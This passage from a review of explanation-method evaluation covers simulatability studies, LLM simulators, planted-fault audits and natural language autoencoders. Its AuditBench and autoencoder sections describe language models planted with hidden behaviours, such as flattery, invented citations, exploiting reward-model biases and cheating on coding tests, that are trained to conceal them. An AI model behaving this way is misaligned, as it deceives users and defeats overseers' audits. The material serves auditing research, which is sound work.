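| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
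| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method. It was the only one to help significantly on two tasks, but Grad-CAM had a higher average over those two. The choice therefore depends on whether a user wants consistency or the largest benefit.

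Utility scores are hard to compare between tasks because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without help. On leaves, people already averaged 75% unaided, so even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.33. Grad-CAM closed a little over half of the gap between unaided and perfect accuracy on huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad closed about 40% of it on leaves. Comparing the utilities of 1.34 and 1.13 directly therefore understates the leaf result.

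The gradient tied for last among the real methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the network uses. A gradient map breaks up a large area of snow into scattered specks, which are hard to recognise as background, but it shows fine features such as veins and leaf edges clearly. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps show large areas better than fine features. This explanation fits the scores, including SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient on huskies but not on leaves. However, the experiment did not vary feature size separately.

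Colin and colleagues also infer from the last row that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. The uninformative map scored slightly below 1 on two tasks and slightly above 1 on the third, and they report no test of whether these differences could be due to chance.

### Why the maps did not help with the foxes

None of the six methods helped people predict the network's output on foxes. Colin and colleagues looked for the cause in three places.

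The maps for foxes were not noticeably less faithful than the others, as measured by deletion scores, which record how fast the network's score falls as the marked pixels are removed. Across methods, better deletion scores did not go with higher utility, and some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had among the best deletion scores. Insertion scores and faithfulness correlation predicted utility no better, although six methods per task is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

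Complexity does not explain the failure of the fox maps, which were no more complex than the others. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how far JPEG, a standard image format, could compress each map. The simplest maps were the most useful on huskies and wolves, and the relation was strong, but the result on leaves was inconclusive.

Their third suggestion is that attributions show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A map can mark a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to their width, their colour or how pointed they are. If the two species have similar ears, people gain little from knowing that the ears matter. With snow and grass, the location is enough because anyone can see the difference.

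To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method marked in images of the two classes and estimated how similar the regions from the two classes would look to people. The scores, where higher means more similar, were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. They report that greater similarity correlated strongly with lower utility, and propose that attributions may stop being useful above a certain similarity, however faithful or simple they are.

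The leaf results don't fit such a threshold. The regions that integrated gradients marked on leaves had a similarity of 0.411, at least as high as for any method on foxes, yet integrated gradients helped people significantly. The correlation is also based on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. The idea is plausible, but a better test would add a description of what the network detects at each location and check whether people's predictions improve.

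The task also used only two of ImageNet's thousand classes, so the failure does not show that attributions are unhelpful across ImageNet. The researchers chose that pair because the network confuses them so often. People saw 15 training images in all, and the network's mistakes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from so few examples, with any kind of explanation.

### Language models as simulators

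Testing one method on one task cost Colin and colleagues only about $50, but a benchmark with many methods, models and datasets would need thousands of people. Researchers have therefore used algorithms in place of people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a separate algorithm to predict the model from its explanations. It reports that the algorithm did relatively well with explanations that people could use and worse with those they could not. Some of the human results came from Hase and Bansal.

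Trained simulators bring back the problem of showing explanations at test time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations by how much they improve the simulator's accuracy, and the simulator sees explanations of the test inputs too. The justification is that the highlighted words are already in the input, but the choice of which words to highlight can also carry information. For example, a trained simulator would soon learn Jacovi and Goldberg's code of commas and full stops and score perfectly.

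In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) feed attribution maps from a translation model into the attention mechanism of a smaller student model and measure how much its translations improve. They acknowledge that the scores can only be used to compare methods, because the maps depend on the finished translation and the student has them at test time. Maps from attention weights were among the three that helped most, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT helped less. This ranking may reflect the student more than the maps. Maps helped more when a network of the same general type could easily reproduce them, and people may need something quite different.

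A language model needs no training for the job, because it can read the instructions and examples that a person would get. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used this to compare concept explanations of text classifiers. One of their classifiers read short biographies and named the person's profession. Each method extracted concepts from the classifier's activations and described each concept by the words that activated it most, or by a ready-made label. The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, then went through three phases:

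1. It received a description of the task and, in most versions, a list of the concepts that mattered for each class.
2. In some versions it saw 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicted the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts, without explanations.

The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts. In some versions, the researchers replaced class names with codes, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". They ran 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7.

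Poché and colleagues compared every pair of methods under identical settings and ranked each method by how many others it beat. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into parts that can only be added together, came first. SAEs and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, tied for second. Raw neurons came fourth, followed by no explanation. Principal components and the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD) came last, so showing them was worse than showing nothing. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments. Non-negative matrix factorisation works only if all activations are zero or positive, so the researchers had to modify some of the classifiers to include it.

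Explanations helped GPT-4o-mini only when codes replaced the class names. When it could see the real names, it did about equally well with and without explanations. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. They also acknowledged having no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

### When the simulator solves the task itself

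Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) returned to this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the experiments with four newer simulators, six datasets and many more random samples, and tested attributions and written reasons as well as concept explanations. The broad ranking held up. SAEs, independent components and a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation beat no explanation, while principal components and SVD stayed near the bottom. But the new experiments cast doubt on what the ranking measures.

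In the simplest condition, a simulator saw the task description and the class names but no examples, no outputs of the classifier and no explanations. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because the classifier was wrong on half the texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. If it also matches a share e of the classifier's errors, its score is

0.5 + 0.5 × e

so a score of 0.7 means matching 40% of the errors. A simulator that knows nothing about the classifier can do this if both read the texts in much the same way. Some biographies of surgeons, for example, may look to any reader like biographies of physicians, and some labels in the dataset may just be wrong.

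The shortcut is clearest on IMDB, a set of film reviews. With only the task description, all four simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels. They gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews but agreed with the classifier about half the time.

Adding explanations changed the simulators' scores little. For three of the four simulators, concepts raised the score by about one to three points over the matching condition without them, while attributions and written reasons raised it less or not at all. Every kind of explanation lowered the average score of the weakest simulator, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the classifier, even where their own answers would differ, generally made their predictions worse.

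The effect is so small that the test can hardly compare methods. LIME came first among ten attribution methods, but its average lead over each of the others was between 0.001 and 0.004, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. Concepts of obviously different quality also scored alike. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the first SAE concept for "dentist" included "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", yet both methods averaged 0.712.

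The original remedy was to hide the class names. The simulator then has to work out what "Class_0" means, and without examples or explanations it can only guess. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a dummy explanation whose concepts were just the class names. For Class_0, it gave "surgeon" as the important concept, which describes nothing about how the classifier works. The dummy beat every real method, with an average lead of 0.022 over SAEs, the closest competitor, and 0.138 over no explanation. When the class names were visible, the dummy was no better than no explanation.

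The dummy works because it lets the simulator translate the codes back into names and then classify the texts itself. Real explanations can also reveal the names. A concept described by "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveals the hidden class, while one described by "Scholarship" does not. Some of the lead that SAEs and similar methods have in *ConSim* may therefore come from descriptions that reveal the class names rather than from explaining the classifier better. Removing the names from the descriptions would not be enough, since synonyms would reveal them too.

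Poché and colleagues recommend several controls for future tests:

- Include a dummy that reveals the labels, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve by itself. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with classes as close as anger and annoyance.
- Choose more inputs on which the model is wrong.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each one separately.
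- Repeat the test on enough samples, and report the size of each difference as well as its significance.

The third control has a weakness in tasks with two classes. If the model is wrong on three quarters of the inputs, a simulator that always gives the true label scores only 0.25, but one that learns from the examples to give the opposite label scores 0.75. This is less of a problem with more classes, because a simulator that knows the model is wrong must still work out which wrong label it predicted.

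Poché and colleagues present the shortcut as a hypothesis. Their results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations, and the explanations may have contained little useful information. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might be better at imitating a classifier it disagrees with, or might just solve the task more often.

### Whether simulators predict as people do

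Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models the same counterfactual test. GPT-4 answered a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and explained its answer. Both groups then predicted its answer to an altered question, for instance about a sports car, first without the explanation and then with it.

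The 28 human participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but with about 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Some explanations misled participants. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although this did not follow from the explanation.

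The language models gained far more than people did. Across explanations from three models, including GPT-4, a weaker simulator improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. Part of the difference from people may arise because people had to answer every time, while the simulators could apparently decline to guess when they had too little information, which would lower their accuracy without explanations. The difference between the two simulators is also a problem, because the same explanations had about half the measured benefit with the stronger simulator.

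*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a second paper by Hong and Roth, uses counterfactual simulation to compare attributions put into words with explanations the model writes itself. According to Poché and colleagues' summary, a model's step-by-step reasoning was a much better basis for prediction than attributions were. It is uncertain whether people would benefit in the same way. In the first study, the language model's predictions matched people's on about 60% of the questions both had answered, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

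## Finding a planted fault with the help of explanations

In a planted-fault test, researchers give a model a known fault and ask an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. Some investigators use an explanation method and others do without, and the result is the difference in their success:

benefit = share of faults found with the method − share found without it

Finding a planted fault is harder than a simulatability test, in which people only predict outputs for inputs that the researchers have chosen. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a simulatability test might include a husky in the snow, which gives people a hint that snow matters. An investigator sees a network that labels ordinary photographs correctly, and has to think of snow unprompted. A hospital or an AI company checking a model before release is in much the same position, because nobody can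 tell it whether anything is wrong, or what. Known-answer tests also use planted features, but a formula usually compares the explanation with the answer, so nobody has to draw a conclusion from the explanation.

### Faulty image classifiers

Early experiments with image classifiers showed that people can look at an explanation of a fault and still not act on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background.

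They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map. The first assigned all importance to the background, and the second weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal. Similarity (SSIM) to the second version was between 0.78 and 0.98, which they took as evidence that the methods had identified the fault. But VarGrad scored 0.98 on the second version and only 0.08 on the first, so the high scores come partly from comparing a method with itself. Most of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first version.

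In the experiment with people, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
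| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the one that relied on the background. Most said its attribution maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound network's. All the reported ratings come from people who saw attributions, so the experiment can't show how much the attributions helped.

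Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a comparison group and asked what happens when users don't know which fault to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They called a network faulty if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the linked class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%. Three measures, all based on SSIM, then compare the maps:

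- The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map of a tagged image with a map that marks only the tag. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty network's maps of untagged images with a sound network's. High is bad, because nothing in the maps would alert a user who has no tagged images.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of tagged images. High is bad, because the sound network ignores the tag.

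The table gives the results for networks that estimate age from X-rays of the hand.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at marking a known tag and the most likely to raise a false alarm. Both results fit the randomisation tests, where its maps resembled an edge detector's, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

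Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods would warn a user about an unknown signal. The middle column supports this for guided backpropagation but not clearly for the others. By their rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps of the two networks differed. However, an engineer with only one network could not make this comparison, and would also need to know how much the maps of two sound networks differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for unknown signals and argues that some explanation methods may detect them.

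They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, the concept method of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. Some participants were told about possible spurious signals.

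| Median rating (1 to 5) | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept explanations rejected the faulty network. People who had not been warned did a little better than the paper's title suggests. With SmoothGrad or concept explanations, their median rating fell from 4 for the sound network to 3 for the faulty one, while the control group's median was 4 for both. However, a tester who hesitates enough to give a 3 may still approve the network.

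### Planted triggers

A heatmap can reveal a fault only if the user has an image that triggers it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it classify an image as a cicada.

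In the first test, attribution methods received images that already contained a trigger patch, an advantage that an investigator would rarely have. Of 16 methods, only occlusion consistently marked the patch better than an edge detector did.

Feature synthesis methods need no such images, because they construct pictures that push the network towards a chosen output. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options after seeing the pictures. Each method's pictures went to 100 people, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method reached an average success rate of 50%, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing the pictures from all nine methods gave the highest average, but not by a significant margin.

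Choosing from eight options is much easier than naming a fault without a list, so these rates probably overstate how often an investigator would succeed. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations and may be easier to find than natural faults.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

A fault in a language model can be a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and the other half on documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to admit to its behaviour.

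The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in 12 of the 13 configurations, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses. Another language model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

| Tool added to chat | Success |
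|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues plain text outside the usual chat format, where it may produce information it would not give as an assistant. The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. None of the three most successful tools explains anything about the model's internals, so an explanation method has to be judged against asking the model better questions.

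Five tools used internal activations: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts activations in a middle layer into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about an activation). How much they helped depended on how the target model was trained. When the target was trained on documents and then trained not to confess with the weaker method, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When it was trained on conversations and then with the weaker method, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger method, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and by 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. The tools would have looked much more useful in a benchmark that included only the easiest models.

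SAEs added little on any type of model, although they helped in individual cases. One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In a model of the type easiest to audit, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. With activation oracles, it found the behaviour in the same model 14 times.

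The general result fits other work on whether such tools are worth training. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) gave a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations with the text around each one. To interpret a new activation, the model looks up similar ones and reads their texts. The method needs no training, but it beat both SAEs and an activation oracle at several tasks, including extracting hidden information from fine-tuned models.

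### From evidence to a correct guess

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quicker test, in which a judge decided whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Investigators under-use good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. In models trained on documents, the plain version led to success in only about 15% of runs for behaviours that the version with a helper reliably revealed.

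Noisy tools also distract investigators. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it had summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. On the easiest models, steering lowered success by 11 points and the summaries lowered it by 5.

Finally, recognising evidence for a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is clearly relevant to anyone who already knows about the cheating. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

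This last cause explains why a tool's score can mislead on its own. The judge already knows the fault and only has to connect the tool's output to it, while the investigator has to choose among all the faults a model might have. The same objection applies to scoring a heatmap by its overlap with a planted tag. Some of the gap may come from the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it could narrow as agents improve. They also note that all their main results come from one base model, and that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

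### Natural language autoencoders

One way to make internal evidence easier to use is to turn it into sentences. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that Anthropic uses to check its models before release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for a close match, measured by

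score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation. Always returning the average would score 0 and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The two models first learn from summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, like the commas and full stops in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling the order of their points. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

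The next test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Anthropic had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic had also trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of these odd habits, which was that the model knew they exploited errors in scoring.

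According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an investigator with no access to the training data found the planted fault in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA texts sometimes mentioned that idea, so the investigator did not have to work it out.

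The increase is large, but the investigator still failed more than five times out of six. Two choices may also have favoured NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but favours tools that supply such evidence. They also built the NLA from the faulty model, so the verbalizer started with whatever that model had learned from the invented documents. Some of its statements may have come from this knowledge rather than from the activation. Either kind of clue would help an investigator, but only a clue from the activation explains what the model was computing at that point.

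When the investigator could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA's explanations of a later layer also didn't mention reward models.

Anthropic describes invented details as the most important limitation of NLAs. When the model was writing a couplet about a man, a carrot and a rabbit, the NLA text quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. General claims about the topic were true more often than specific ones, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. People can check claims about the input against the input, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. NLAs also take a lot of compute because they generate about 500 tokens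 for each activation, and applying them to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Tests of these autoencoders since May 2026

A text can help identify an activation without describing it correctly. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The claim is false, but it points towards the right region of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the topic harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims.

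*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method. Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses Anthropic's evidence that NLAs detect when Claude suspects a test. For example, rewriting test prompts to look more realistic made such suspicions rarer in the NLA texts. The paper accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but this does not show that the texts describe that state accurately.

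Experiments with secret words provide a clearer check, because the researchers know the answer. A model learns to hint at a word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four original models to 12 copies fine-tuned in this way. The NLAs' explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging for an auditor who cannot train a new NLA for every copy, although a verbalizer might also guess a word like "snow" from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and put the difference into words. This recovered the secret for most of their models.

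Better reconstruction does not always produce a more useful text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on several tasks similar to auditing. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani did the work as an Anthropic Fellow, so this is not an independent test. In one task, Qwen had to judge when a book was written or what a writer's native language was. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA texts about its own activations than when it read the original passage, so the NLA revealed knowledge that the model could not otherwise report.

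All their scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the reconstruction score had improved further, but the scores for working out a book's date and for revealing how the model solved maths problems had fallen. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces some information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. They reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the texts became vague.

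The most serious doubt is whether explanations help find faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that some feature of a prompt causes a model's behaviour, by editing the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes. A predictor had to say in advance whether it would. None of three activation-based tools, including NLAs, made the predictions better than reading the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool. Yet the same kinds of tools clearly helped in games with planted faults. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

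## Why formal scores and human results come apart

A researcher who chooses an explanation method by its score on a metric, and expects people to benefit, relies on an argument like this:

1. A higher score means that the explanation is truer of the model.
2. A truer explanation contains what the user needs.
3. The user can extract it.
4. The task rewards having it.

If all four premises hold, a higher score means better results for the user. But even if each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only 41% of the time.

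The first premise is doubtful because comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two metrics meant to measure faithfulness, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Even a perfect faithfulness metric would not establish the other three premises.

### True explanations without the answer

An explanation can be completely true but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that just repeats the model's output.

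*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail in a similar way. It considers users who want to know what happens when one feature changes a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

A model f with a single feature shows the problem. Let the input be x = 1 and the replacement value 0. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(1) − f(0), so SHAP and integrated gradients both assign that whole difference to the feature.

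| Model | f(x) | Attribution at x = 1 | If x increases slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 0 | Output rises |

A and B have the same attribution but respond to the change in opposite ways. A and C behave identically near the input but have different attributions. The attributions all correctly measure the difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0, but the applicant did not ask about that difference. The gradients of A, B and C are 1, −2 and 1, which give the right answer for a small enough change.

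The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the replacement values lie outside the range the user asks about.
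- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right about any model that rises, and sensitivity is the lowest chance for any model that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

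specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Models A and B both have an attribution of 1, but "rises" is the correct answer only for A. A user who responds to this attribution by answering "rises" with probability p is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always sum to 1, as they do for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5), so no way of reading the attribution has a better guarantee than tossing a coin.

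This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might rarely look like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. This is true if the replacement values average zero, but they don't state that condition. With n = 2 and a single replacement value of 0.71, the signs disagree for only about 3% of the models.

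Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result matters less because each feature was a single pixel, and few users would ask about one pixel.

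### Simpler models and direct queries

One reply to the theorem is that a user may know that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues work out when this helps. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that agree with the prediction. From these, they keep only the models that would have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of inputs.

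By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. (A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions about single features.) An input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny region, so it can produce any predictions on the sample without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, so it cannot give every input in a large enough sample its own region.

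The model has to be simple in the right way, though. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies if the model's slope is limited. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when features are correlated, attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions, and that attributions to groups of features do better. "Informative" is also a low standard, because an explanation meets it by narrowing down how the model could behave in a tiny region around the input, and a loan applicant needs to know more than that.

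The other reply is to skip the attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by ε, and the output cannot change faster than L per unit. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the output changes by ε at some point away from the edge of the range, it must also change at least slightly at every point within a distance ε/L on either side, which gives the 2ε/L. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time.

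Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 trials to pass 90% for ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark. Direct queries therefore work well for a specific question about a few features. They help less when someone doesn't know what to ask, like the AuditBench investigators who missed a hidden behaviour even when a tool had returned relevant evidence.

A metric may also measure something other than what people want to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often want to know why a network chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", whereas deletion and insertion test only what supports "husky". The paper proposes metrics that track the gap between the two classes' probabilities as marked pixels are removed. People also needed to know what separated two similar classes in Colin and colleagues' fox task, where none of the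 maps helped.

### Explanations that people misread

Researchers can read too much into an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. But a criterion's effects can cancel out in its Shapley value. If one of two criteria raises the output by 1 when applied alone and lowers it by 1 when applied after the other, its Shapley value is zero, although it changes the output in both cases.

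In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 183 ordinary users photographs of meals and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put fat above a given share of the meal's nutrients. Participants also saw the true fat content and one of two kinds of explanation, either four meals that the AI treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

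For a quarter of the meals, the AI made a mistake that was visible in the explanation, such as listing avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. People still judged the similar meals appropriate 47% of the time and the ingredients appropriate 50% of the time. They predicted the AI's answer correctly in only about 40% of these cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. They probably relied on the true fat content instead of using the mistake shown in the explanation to work out what the AI would conclude.

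### Tasks that do not reward the explanation

Even a well-understood explanation cannot help much with a task that people already do well. If the explanation lets them correct a quarter of their mistakes, their accuracy rises by 10 percentage points when they start at 60%, but by only about 1 point when they start at 95%.

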